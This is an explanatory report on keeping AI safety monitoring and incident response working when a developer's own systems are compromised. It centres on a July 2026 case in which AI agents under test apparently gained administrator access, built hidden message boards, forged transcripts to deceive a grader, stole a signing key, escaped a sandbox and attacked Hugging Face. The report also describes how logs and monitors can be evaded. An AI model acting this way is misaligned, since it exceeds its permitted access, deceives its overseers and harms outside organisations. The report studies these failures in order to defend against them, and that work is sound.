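# Keeping AI safety monitoring and incident response running when a developer's own systems are compromised

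## What AI safety work at a developer depends on

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them before release, monitor what they do in use, and intervene when something goes wrong. These safety functions (evaluation, monitoring and incident response) run on the developer's own computers, accounts and networks, which can be compromised. A system is compromised when an intruder, an insider or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) has unauthorized access to it or control over it. A compromise can make the tools of safety work unavailable or unreliable when the developer most needs them. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies plan for the same problem and call this continuity planning.

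### An ordinary day

Suppose a researcher starts an evaluation. She logs in through the company's identity service and requests capacity from the cluster scheduler, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines. The scheduler starts a few hundred containers (small, isolated computing environments), each with an agent working on a test task. The agents fetch software packages from an internal repository. The job takes access tokens from a secrets store and writes a transcript of every step to a log store.

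OpenAI described a real set-up of this kind in its August 2026 technical report on a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Its research environment gives each run its own container, which gets packages from an internal mirror so it doesn't need to contact public registries. One of the tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI runs it without the classifiers that block such work in its commercial products, to measure the model's full ability. With that layer of protection missing, the infrastructure around the test matters more.

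The monitor that flags an agent is often a language model too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to build one. A developer can prompt an existing model to classify another model's inputs and outputs, or train a model for the job, and can send doubtful cases to human reviewers. People judge ambiguous cases better, at least for now, but they are slow and hard to scale. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of model runs for misbehaviour, far more than staff could read by hand. OpenAI's main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as deception or sabotage.

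A monitor that reads more of an agent's history depends more on stored logs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token in the attempt and blocked it. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them at run time, so the whole token never reached the scanner. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire course of an agent's work and can pause the session and alert the user. Such a monitor catches more than a filter that judges one message at a time, but it needs complete logs that may reach back days, so a gap in the log store impairs it more.

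The flag has to reach a person. OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are allowed to end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. To do this, the on-call engineer needs a working phone and login, readable logs, a channel to colleagues and a scheduler that accepts the stop command. OpenAI is also working on a mechanism that would end evaluations if nobody answers the page. Stopping an evaluation would then no longer depend on the engineer, but the systems that carry out the stop would still have to work.

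Earlier work on incident response assumed that most of these systems would be working. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses a four-stage process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up. In one of its scenarios, a security team learns from the press that people are misusing a model. The team's manager calls an emergency meeting, the team analyses the data and cuts the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and the company informs customers by email and through its API. The plan is sensible for a misused model, but every step after the press report relies on the company's own systems.

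### What fails with each dependency

The table below assumes a developer has only one of each system. Its entries are inferred from the set-up just described, and nobody has measured them. A developer with duplicate systems would do better.

| Dependency lost | Evaluation | Monitoring | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | No new runs; current runs go on | Goes on until its own credentials expire | Fails: responders cannot reach the controls |
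| Network | Fails | Fails | Fails for anyone working remotely |
| Cluster scheduler | No new runs | Fails if the monitor runs on the same cluster | No normal way to stop a job |
| Software repository | Fails when a run needs a package | Goes on, but without updates | Can stop jobs, cannot rebuild systems |
| Log store | Results go missing | Fails | Can stop jobs, cannot tell what happened |
| Stored secrets | Fails at the next restart | Fails at the next restart | Cannot replace stolen credentials |
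| Messaging and paging | Goes on | Flags reach nobody | Starts late or never |
| AI model that reads logs | Fails if the model also grades answers | Only simple rules remain | Slower: people read logs by hand |

Losing login is arguably the worst failure in the table, because agents that are already running continue while the people who could stop them are locked out. Losing the network can disable all three functions at once. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a dependency. Login and the scheduler are part of the control plane, which consists of the systems that start, stop and configure other systems, and the accounts allowed to do so. An attacker who holds the control plane can switch the monitor off without having to break it.

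### Unavailable, false or exposed

The table covers only the loss of safety functions. A compromise can also leave a function running but producing false output, or working correctly while an attacker copies the secrets it uses.

False output can be worse than none because people act on it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum generally tie their safeguards to test results. When a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability, the developer has to add protections and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the evaluation breaks down, the developer knows that it has no result and can wait. But if someone has tampered with the evaluation so that the score falls below the threshold, the developer doesn't add the protections and has no reason to run the test again. Similarly, a simple automatic check can detect that a monitor has stopped sending signals, but it won't catch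 a monitor that reads doctored logs and keeps reporting that nothing is wrong.

There is some evidence that this is a practical concern. OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally read. In another case, an agent replaced a trusted test image in the software repository's cache with one it had made, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute. Both findings are somewhat reassuring, but they come from OpenAI's own investigation, and successful forgeries are the ones an investigator is least likely to notice.

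Missing monitor output is safer than forged output only if somebody notices the gap and stops the work the monitor was supposed to cover. If the agents keep running unwatched, a blank log is about as bad as a forged one. During an incident, a responder may also prefer a partly wrong monitor to none, if she knows which parts to distrust.

When a safety function's secrets are exposed, the harm comes later. These secrets include access tokens, test answers, and the instructions its monitors follow. If test answers leak into a model's training data, the model's later scores on those tests mean little. Someone who has read a monitor's instructions can look for gaps in them. An attacker with a stolen token might log in as the monitoring service and write false records that show no problems. Restoring the service does not undo any of this, so the developer has to find out which secrets the attacker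 could have read and replace them all.

### Where compromises come from

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research on what would most improve AI security. Their priorities cover the main sources of compromise. The paper ranks a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. It also calls for vetting staff with access to sensitive capabilities and for threat models of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. In cost-effectiveness, incident response playbooks ranked third and the threat models fifth. These rankings reflect expert opinion, not incident counts. Several contributors have a commercial interest. Gekker, for example, works for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses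 that its recommendations could enlarge that market.

Unlike outside intruders, insiders and agents already hold valid credentials, because they need them for their work. An agent need not be hostile to get around security restrictions. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the user told an agent to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, then found one and posted the results publicly. Agents went much further in July 2026, when they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

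Outsiders can get in through suppliers. The clearest example at an AI developer so far is the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of open-source software libraries that programmers download from the public registry npm. According to Mint's *OpenAI says no user data stolen after supply-chain hackers accessed employee devices*, the attackers published 84 malicious versions across 42 TanStack packages. TanStack explained in The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) that the attackers used the project's own automated build system to steal its publishing token as it was created. They did this through a cache that everyone involved trusted, without stealing anyone's password. The malicious packages then searched the computers of those who installed them for GitHub tokens, cloud keys and build system secrets. The wider campaign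 also hit packages linked to the French developer Mistral AI and to Guardrails AI, whose software checks the output of language models, which shows that attackers can also get in through a supplier of safety tools.

Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those infected, according to the company's statement *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026). The malware reached a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and it stole what OpenAI called limited credential material. The repositories also contained the signing certificates that prove OpenAI's applications are genuine, including those for iOS, macOS and Windows (one passage of the statement adds Android). OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had touched user data or production systems, or that anyone had misused the credentials. After an earlier attack through a code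 library called Axios, OpenAI had begun introducing protections in phases, but these two devices had not yet received them.

OpenAI did not mention its safety functions in the statement, and nothing in it suggests that the attackers reached them. But a developer's response to an attack can disable its safety functions even if the attackers never reach them. OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, revoked user sessions, replaced all credentials across the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment. These measures are all good practice, but each corresponds to a row in the table above. If a monitor had logged in with one of those credentials, replacing it could have stopped the monitor, and the restriction on deployment would have hindered an engineer trying to repair it.

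A stolen credential can stay useful for a long time if defenders overlook it. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported on another victim, the security company CrowdSec. Someone had used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account.

### Continuity and its two objectives

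Continuity means keeping a function going at an acceptable level through a disruption, or restoring it within a set time. A developer can maintain continuity even when most of its work has stopped. For example, if the cluster running its monitoring model goes down, it can let its few most important jobs continue while engineers read the logs from those jobs by hand, and hold everything else until the monitor is back.

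Planners express "within a set time" as two numbers. The recovery time objective is the longest time that a function may be down. If a developer sets it at one hour for its monitor, and otherwise aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, an agent that misbehaves just as the monitor fails could go unreported for an hour and a half, assuming that the monitor catches up on its backlog at once. The recovery point objective is the longest period of recent data that may be lost. A developer that copies its logs to a separate place every four hours can lose up to four hours of them, so it cannot promise a recovery point objective shorter than that. Four hours is a lot for safety work, because the agent that broke out of its sandbox to post on GitHub needed only about one hour, and the record of the whole episode could be lost.

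Preventing intrusions is a different task from continuity. Firewalls, vetting and careful handling of packages make a compromise less likely, while continuity planning assumes that one has already happened. The two infected laptops are a fair reason to assume this, since the company knew of the danger, had chosen the right protections and was still installing them. Money and staff spent on continuity are not available for prevention, and a good recovery plan is not enough to protect a developer that is easy to break into. But some measures help with both. Keeping the monitor's credentials apart from those of ordinary code repositories makes them harder to steal and lets the company replace the other credentials without switching the monitor off.

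Keeping a commercial product online is a different goal from keeping its safety functions working. A product team succeeds when customers can keep using the model, but a safety team would count it as a failure if the model kept running without its monitor, and may accept stopping the model instead. OpenAI said the July compromise did not affect the availability of its products, so a team that watched only for product outages would have had nothing to report. The two goals can also conflict. OpenAI left its exposed macOS certificate valid until 12 June, 30 days after the announcement, because revoking it at once could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its apps. The delay was defensible because OpenAI had arranged for Apple's systems to refuse new software under the old certificate and promised to act sooner if it saw misuse. Customers also complain quickly when a product breaks,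 whereas hardly anyone outside the company can tell when an evaluation stops working.

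## The July 2026 compromise of OpenAI's research systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over parts of the company's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July, almost eight weeks after some of its staff first saw agents getting around their restrictions. It had rebuilt one of its servers in early July after discovering that agents had administrator rights on it, but the agents were back on the internet within two days.

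The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, a package repository, and was the internal mirror from which agents in the research environment installed software. According to OpenAI, many of the agents shared a single login. In May, agents discovered that they could also leave files on the server, and they began using the files to pass messages to each other. The server was also connected to the outside network, so an agent could get around its own internet restrictions by having the server fetch web pages for it.

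### The signals before the rebuild

OpenAI dates the first successful use of this route to 26 May at 18:24 (all times in this section are UTC). Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also found cases of prohibited internet access. OpenAI's technical report does not identify the team or describe its response. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI disallowed the access. If it did, the block was ineffective, because by 4 June agents were sending requests through the server to outside addresses of their choosing.

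Because of the delay, a new model gained access to the repository, something the server's logs could not have shown. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference that the company started training this highly persistent model on 11 June. The model also had access to the messages that earlier models had left in the repository, and it later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

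At 20:15 on 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in how the repository renewed login tokens and made themselves administrators. On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, and found that agents were using the repository to leave messages for each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

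OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. On-call staff may have learned to expect signs of hacking, which are normal during a run because ExploitGym asks agents to hack. But each agent's task was to break into its assigned target, which does not require sweeping the surrounding network. It is also unclear whether the responders found out about the administrator rights, which the agents kept for another eight days.

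The agents lost their administrator access because they overloaded the server, which became unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorized account, extra repositories, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings. They opened a security incident at 19:50, just under nine days after the agents had become administrators. The outage led responders to examine the server, so agents that hadn't caused one might have kept their access longer.

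### Why the rebuild failed

OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, 5 hours and 26 minutes after responders opened the incident. New workloads no longer received the shared login, and OpenAI had blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. At 12:56, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

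The recovery time was good, but at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. This happened 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt server came online, and at most about a day after the evaluations resumed.

OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but the repository had others and was still connected to both the agents and the outside network. By 16:01 on 8 July the agents also had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names instead of in files as before. Removing the shared login did not prevent this, because the entry point they used required no login, according to Willison.

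The rebuild also left the agents unchanged. The agents that set up the second board ran on the model that had been in training while the first board was open, and OpenAI later found that the model's training had in rare cases rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. A human intruder can also remember what worked last time, but OpenAI, unlike most victims, controlled the intruder and could have kept the agents switched off until it understood the first break-in.

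It did not, partly because the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days earlier. To someone without that knowledge, the incident looked like a hacked server, and rebuilding a hacked server is sensible.

The agents became administrators again at 08:46 on 13 July, a little over a week after the rebuild. They used another previously unknown flaw to run commands inside the repository and steal its signing key, the secret it uses to mark login tokens as genuine. Anyone with the key can create a valid administrator login at any time. Agents left the key, the means of decrypting it and code for forging logins in a part of the repository's cache that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found this material and used it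 to become administrators again. These agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release.

The repository accepted the forged login, so the stolen key was still valid after six days. Deleting rogue accounts or malicious software would not have shut the agents out, because they could forge another login. OpenAI would have had to replace the key, but it did not yet know about the theft. Routinely replacing the key every few days might have limited the damage, but would also have interrupted whatever relied on it.

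### 19 July by the clock

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected any OpenAI data. OpenAI's own alert came two days later. It concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related activity tied to the repository | – |
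| 14:43 | Agents steal build-system tokens and read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath the repository | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a repository administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:00 | Agents take over the connection points of a live test target | 4 h 57 min |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the challenge that the test had set | 5 h 31 min |
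| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included the repository's master keys and the sensor credentials of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports that agents read these credentials but does not describe any use of them against the tool. Responders began stopping runs 2 hours and 54 minutes after 14:43, the time OpenAI's timeline gives for the reading of the secrets. That time is approximate, because OpenAI lists the theft of the tokens, the reading of the secrets and the testing of several other systems under the same entry, and the work may have taken a while.

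If responders had applied the 30-minute rule that OpenAI now has for its chain-of-thought monitors to this alert, they would have stopped the tests at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents got to the secrets. This assumes they could stop everything quickly. In late August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to let responders halt evaluations by type across the company.

The timeline lists no clear action by responders in the five and a half hours between 12:03 and 17:37, so outsiders cannot tell how long it took someone to see the alert, trace it to ExploitGym, or decide to stop. Without that detail, it is hard to know whether responders needed a better paging system or clearer authority to make the decision.

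The timing may have mattered, because 12:03 UTC on 19 July was just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, and the 5 July alert came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. OpenAI does not discuss staffing, and three dates are too few to prove anything, but agents keep working through weekends, when most of a company's experts are off.

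Another entry, at 17:11, records that pods (groups of running containers) and storage volumes created by agents were deleted, but not who deleted them. If the agents did, they were removing evidence while responders were still investigating.

OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. It also said that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's repository. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

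### Containment from 20 to 29 July

After stopping the first runs, OpenAI took these steps:

- In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, and put in place fixes for the latest routes to administrator rights.
- Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting at all. It cut off outbound network access for workloads in the research environment, required every workload to run inside a small virtual machine, and blocked access to the package repository, which it later removed from the environment altogether.
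- It wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and started a full rebuild of the cluster, the database and the storage.
- By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of internal research models behind the attack, and OpenAI had locked down the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it.
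- On 29 July, OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. It had received little traffic, and staff had identified it only after the shutdown of 23 July.

OpenAI also moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. In early July, it had only fixed the server and restarted the agents.

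The late checkpoint, though a small item on the list, came six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. A developer can only stop the copies of a model that it knows about, so it needs a current record of where every version runs, and one it can trust while an intruder has access to its systems. OpenAI's report is also unclear on whether the shutdown covered the Astra-family model that had found the signing key.

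The containment also removed a safety function, because ExploitGym stayed disabled. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations were not automatically allowed to restart. OpenAI had good reason to accept this after what happened in the last run, but while the tests were off, it could not use them to measure new models.

### The argument over hindsight

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on the pressure for a fuller explanation. An OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report after the company finished its review. OpenAI published the report on 26 August and conceded in it that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

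Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found this far too mild. He pointed out that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, used "should" where the technical report used "could". He thought the worst failure was that staff more than once saw agents communicating and let them continue without telling the people in charge. He was also baffled that OpenAI restarted the tests in July, apparently without asking how so many separate agents had learned the same exploit; asking would probably have led responders to the message board.

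The appeal to hindsight is a better excuse for late May than for 27 June. In late May, one team had seen an agent behave oddly during training, and few people would have predicted an attack on another company from that. Mowshowitz writes that the team decided not to act, but OpenAI reports only what the team observed. His charge fits 27 June much better. By then responders had correctly identified the message board and the use of the repository to move through the network. They could see that agents had left the bounds of their test without knowing what would happen in July, and stopping one evaluation run would have caused little disruption.

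OpenAI's other explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, so recognizing it can take several specialist teams. This is plausible and fits what happened on 5 July, when responders understood the hacked server well but missed the communication between agents. However, this explanation concerns how the company was organized and does not show that the signals were weak. OpenAI has since announced new rules on when staff must escalate such behaviour, and it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

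Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blamed inadequate monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI's own timeline lists no alerts from 8 to 18 July, which supports her account of that period. OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised an alert before the break-in at Hugging Face. But better monitoring would not have changed the outcome on 27 June. An alert did arrive then, about a day after the agents became administrators, and people who had correctly diagnosed the problem let the run continue.

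OpenAI's account of who knew what has also shifted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*, covering the Black Hat talk in early August, reported that the message board grew for about two months without staff noticing. Three weeks later, the technical report disclosed the observations of May and June. Metz and Stone accordingly wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known since late May that models were reaching the open internet, though strictly only one team had known. The Black Hat speakers may not yet have known about those observations, since the investigation was still under way.

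### What outsiders could check

The main outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers about a week of events. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the message board. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and the investigation stopped at 13 July.

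METR's evidence for that week is strong. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the rebuilt board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures, drawn from the agents' own records, confirm that the rebuild had failed and show the scale of the failure. METR also found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Some had also falsified parts of their transcripts to deceive the scorer. These findings correct OpenAI's report, which describes the agents as looking for models, datasets and solutions that would help with their tasks.

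The terms of the investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI's own account is therefore the source for the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, the times in the table above, and the containment steps. OpenAI says it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but does not specify which ones. CrowdStrike was also working for OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face provides a more independent check, but only on the link between the two incidents.

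OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its claims but admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. One commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after setting very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, by law if necessary.

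OpenAI's technical report does not include the prompt that researchers gave the agents. Forlini noted that it has no code and none of the real messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. The Hugging Face report, by contrast, contains lines of code and evidence from its systems. Mowshowitz wanted the technical report to include the reasoning of both OpenAI's employees and its models. The employees' reasoning is the more serious gap for improving incident response, because without it outsiders cannot tell what the on-call staff believed on 27 June or which facts they passed on.

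The chronology may be incomplete. In September, Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reported that agents had started using a public website, DseWiki, as another bulletin board in May. They discussed how to cheat in tests and hide what they did. The website's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, more than three weeks before the alert at OpenAI, and spent evenings deleting pages by hand while the agents created new ones about four times as fast. The edits stopped on 22 June. About half of the user names suggested a link to OpenAI, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of where the agents came from. OpenAI's technical report does not mention the website.

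State authorities may obtain information that METR could not request. According to Axios, in the week the technical report came out, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

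## Monitoring when its own systems may be compromised

By the evening of 19 July, agents at OpenAI had administrator rights on the package repository and had read the credentials of the sensors meant to detect intruders. Responders could no longer assume that their records were complete or accurate. Monitoring then helps only if the intruder cannot change what the monitor reads.

A record of an agent's action goes through five steps before a person reads it: capture, transport, storage, analysis and alert. An intruder who controls one step can hide from that person, even if the other four work.

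### Capture and transport

The July agents attacked the capture step. Many believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show something that hadn't happened. A program near an agent's container receives each command, runs it and returns the output, and the transcript records the exchange. METR found that on 9 July agents learned to put forged text in front of the real output. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to suppress the real output. A few hours later, another paused the program that handled commands and put a fake one in its place. From then on, an agent could appear to run one command while running a different one. In one test, a command that should have printed REAL returned SPOOFTEST.

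The safeguard is to record the agent's actions from outside the workload, on a layer the agent cannot reach. For example, a network gateway logs every outgoing connection regardless of what the transcript shows. If the transcript shows an agent sleeping while the gateway log shows it downloading files, one of the records is wrong. OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that host its research workloads. It is also adding monitoring of logins, networks and the control plane across all its research environments.

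Monitoring from outside the container captures less of what an agent is doing. A gateway records where a connection went and how much data it carried, but usually not why it was made. A sensor on the host machine is outside only until an agent breaks out onto that machine, as happened on 19 July. The agents' written reasoning may have been the more trustworthy record in July, because a model's reasoning normally comes from the servers that run the model and doesn't pass through the container. METR looked for agents trying to falsify their reasoning and found none.

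Records should leave the machine soon after they are captured. An intruder who controls the connection can drop, delay or alter records, or use the connection to reach the log store. One-way transfer prevents the intruder from reaching the log store this way. The strictest form uses hardware with a light transmitter on the sending side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. A cheaper version is an account that can add records but not read or delete them. With the hardware, the receiver cannot request a lost record again, so the sender numbers its records and sends each more than once, and a missing number raises an alarm.

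Sending records elsewhere immediately would also have helped METR. OpenAI's containers occasionally reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of an agent's transcript. METR estimates that 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board was lost this way. Some agents considered triggering a reset deliberately to erase evidence of their cheating. METR saw no sign that any succeeded, but acknowledges that a successful attempt might have erased its own traces.

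### Storage and hash chains

At the storage step, an intruder can edit or delete old records. Append-only storage prevents this by allowing new records but no changes to existing ones. It has to be kept in separate accounts, with a login system that the research environment doesn't share, because an administrator who can switch off the restriction can then edit the records. Each workload also needs a limit on how much it can write. The part of the repository that served as the main message board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it, and an intruder could fill a log store in the same way.

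OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the cluster running the repository. METR had seen agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, and thought it unlikely that they had altered the copy in any important way. It could not rule out such changes because it had no transcripts from the final days. If OpenAI had copied the entries to separate storage every hour from 8 July, METR could have compared the copies to check for changes.

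A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record together with the previous fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

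| Record | Content | Fingerprint covers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, agent 12 installs a package | Record 1 | a41f |
| 2 | 09:01, agent 12 creates an administrator account | Record 2 and a41f | 7c08 |
| 3 | 09:02, agent 12 opens a web page | Record 3 and 7c08 | e95b |

Suppose an intruder changes record 2 to "agent 12 installs another package". An auditor who recalculates its fingerprint gets, say, 31d6 instead of 7c08, and knows the record was altered. A careful intruder would also recalculate the fingerprints of records 2 and 3 so that the chain is consistent again. The chain would then end in, say, 52aa instead of e95b, but the auditor can notice this only if someone stored e95b where the intruder cannot change it. The auditor can use the same copy to detect whether the intruder has deleted record 3 from the end. A developer therefore has to send the latest fingerprint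 elsewhere every few minutes, since records added after the last copy have no protection.

A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed a record since it entered the chain, not that the record was true. If OpenAI had chained its transcripts, the chain would have preserved the word SPOOFTEST and contained no trace of actions that nobody had recorded.

*The agents used better integrity primitives than their*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a remedy that starts earlier. The program that runs commands should sit outside the agent's reach and sign each record with a key the agent doesn't hold. It also recommends forward security, which means regularly replacing the key and destroying the old one, so that someone who steals today's key cannot forge yesterday's records. Agents on the message board had started signing their own messages after one impersonated another. At least 19 of them published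 keys, though they signed only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages. Signing is an old and well-understood technique, but it would not have been enough in July if the signing program had run where the agents replaced the command handler.

### Analysis, alerts and test signals

An intruder can corrupt the analysis of logs without altering them, by writing text that misleads the AI model reading it. OpenAI found that its agents had tried this on their automatic grader. A monitor may also misread an unaltered record. METR's first search of the transcripts for deception missed all the forged command outputs. A later search aimed at tampering found them in 96 transcripts but overlooked several cases, including one by the agent that founded the main message board.

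One way to check for missing transcripts is to compare records from different systems. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Only one had no traceable author, which is good evidence that few relevant agents were missing from the transcripts. A developer could similarly compare its transcripts with its network logs every day and treat any unexplained connection as an alert.

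An alert still has to reach someone who can understand it. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* worried about an employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents and sees each one only through layers of AI-written summaries. Agents might work together without any single transcript revealing it, and a summary could make their behaviour look harmless. Attaching the original passage to every alert would let the employee check the summary, but it would not reduce the number of alerts.

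If an intruder disables the paging system or the monitor, the person on call receives no alerts, just as on a day without incidents. Regular test signals let that person tell the difference. The simplest is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals while it is running. After a wave of container resets, one of the July agents built a heartbeat, a background process that posted to the board at regular intervals, so the others could tell from the last message when the next reset had happened.

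A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that it can still detect anything. To test detection, a developer can plant a harmless imitation of a violation, such as a test job that tries to create an administrator account, and check that it passes through all five steps and produces a page. A timer on a separate system alerts staff through its own channel if the page doesn't arrive.

Suppose the developer plants a test every 15 minutes and allows five minutes for the page to arrive. A broken monitor then goes unnoticed for at most 20 minutes. If one test in 1,000 gets lost for a harmless reason, staff get a false alarm about every ten days. Waiting for two missed tests in a row would prevent almost all false alarms, provided the losses are unrelated, but an outage could then go unnoticed for up to 35 minutes.

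Intruders may also learn to pass the tests. METR reports that agents reasoned about faking the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure ran. The developer should therefore vary the timing and content of its tests and keep the schedule outside the research environment. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and tripwires, which are baits that no legitimate job needs to touch. It has not said how often the probes will run or whether a failed probe will page anyone.

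### Why a third monitor may add little

The protection that extra monitors give against a compromised one depends on what the monitors share. Suppose each of two monitors misses an intrusion with probability 0.10 (all numbers here are illustrative). If their misses are independent, both miss with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

Now suppose that 20% of misses have a shared cause, such as an intruder altering the log store that both monitors read. The probability of a shared miss is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Each monitor also has a 0.08 probability of missing the intrusion from a separate cause, and the probability that both do is 0.08² = 0.0064. The total probability that both monitors miss the intrusion is therefore about 0.026, more than two and a half times the 0.01 for independent monitors. Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model.

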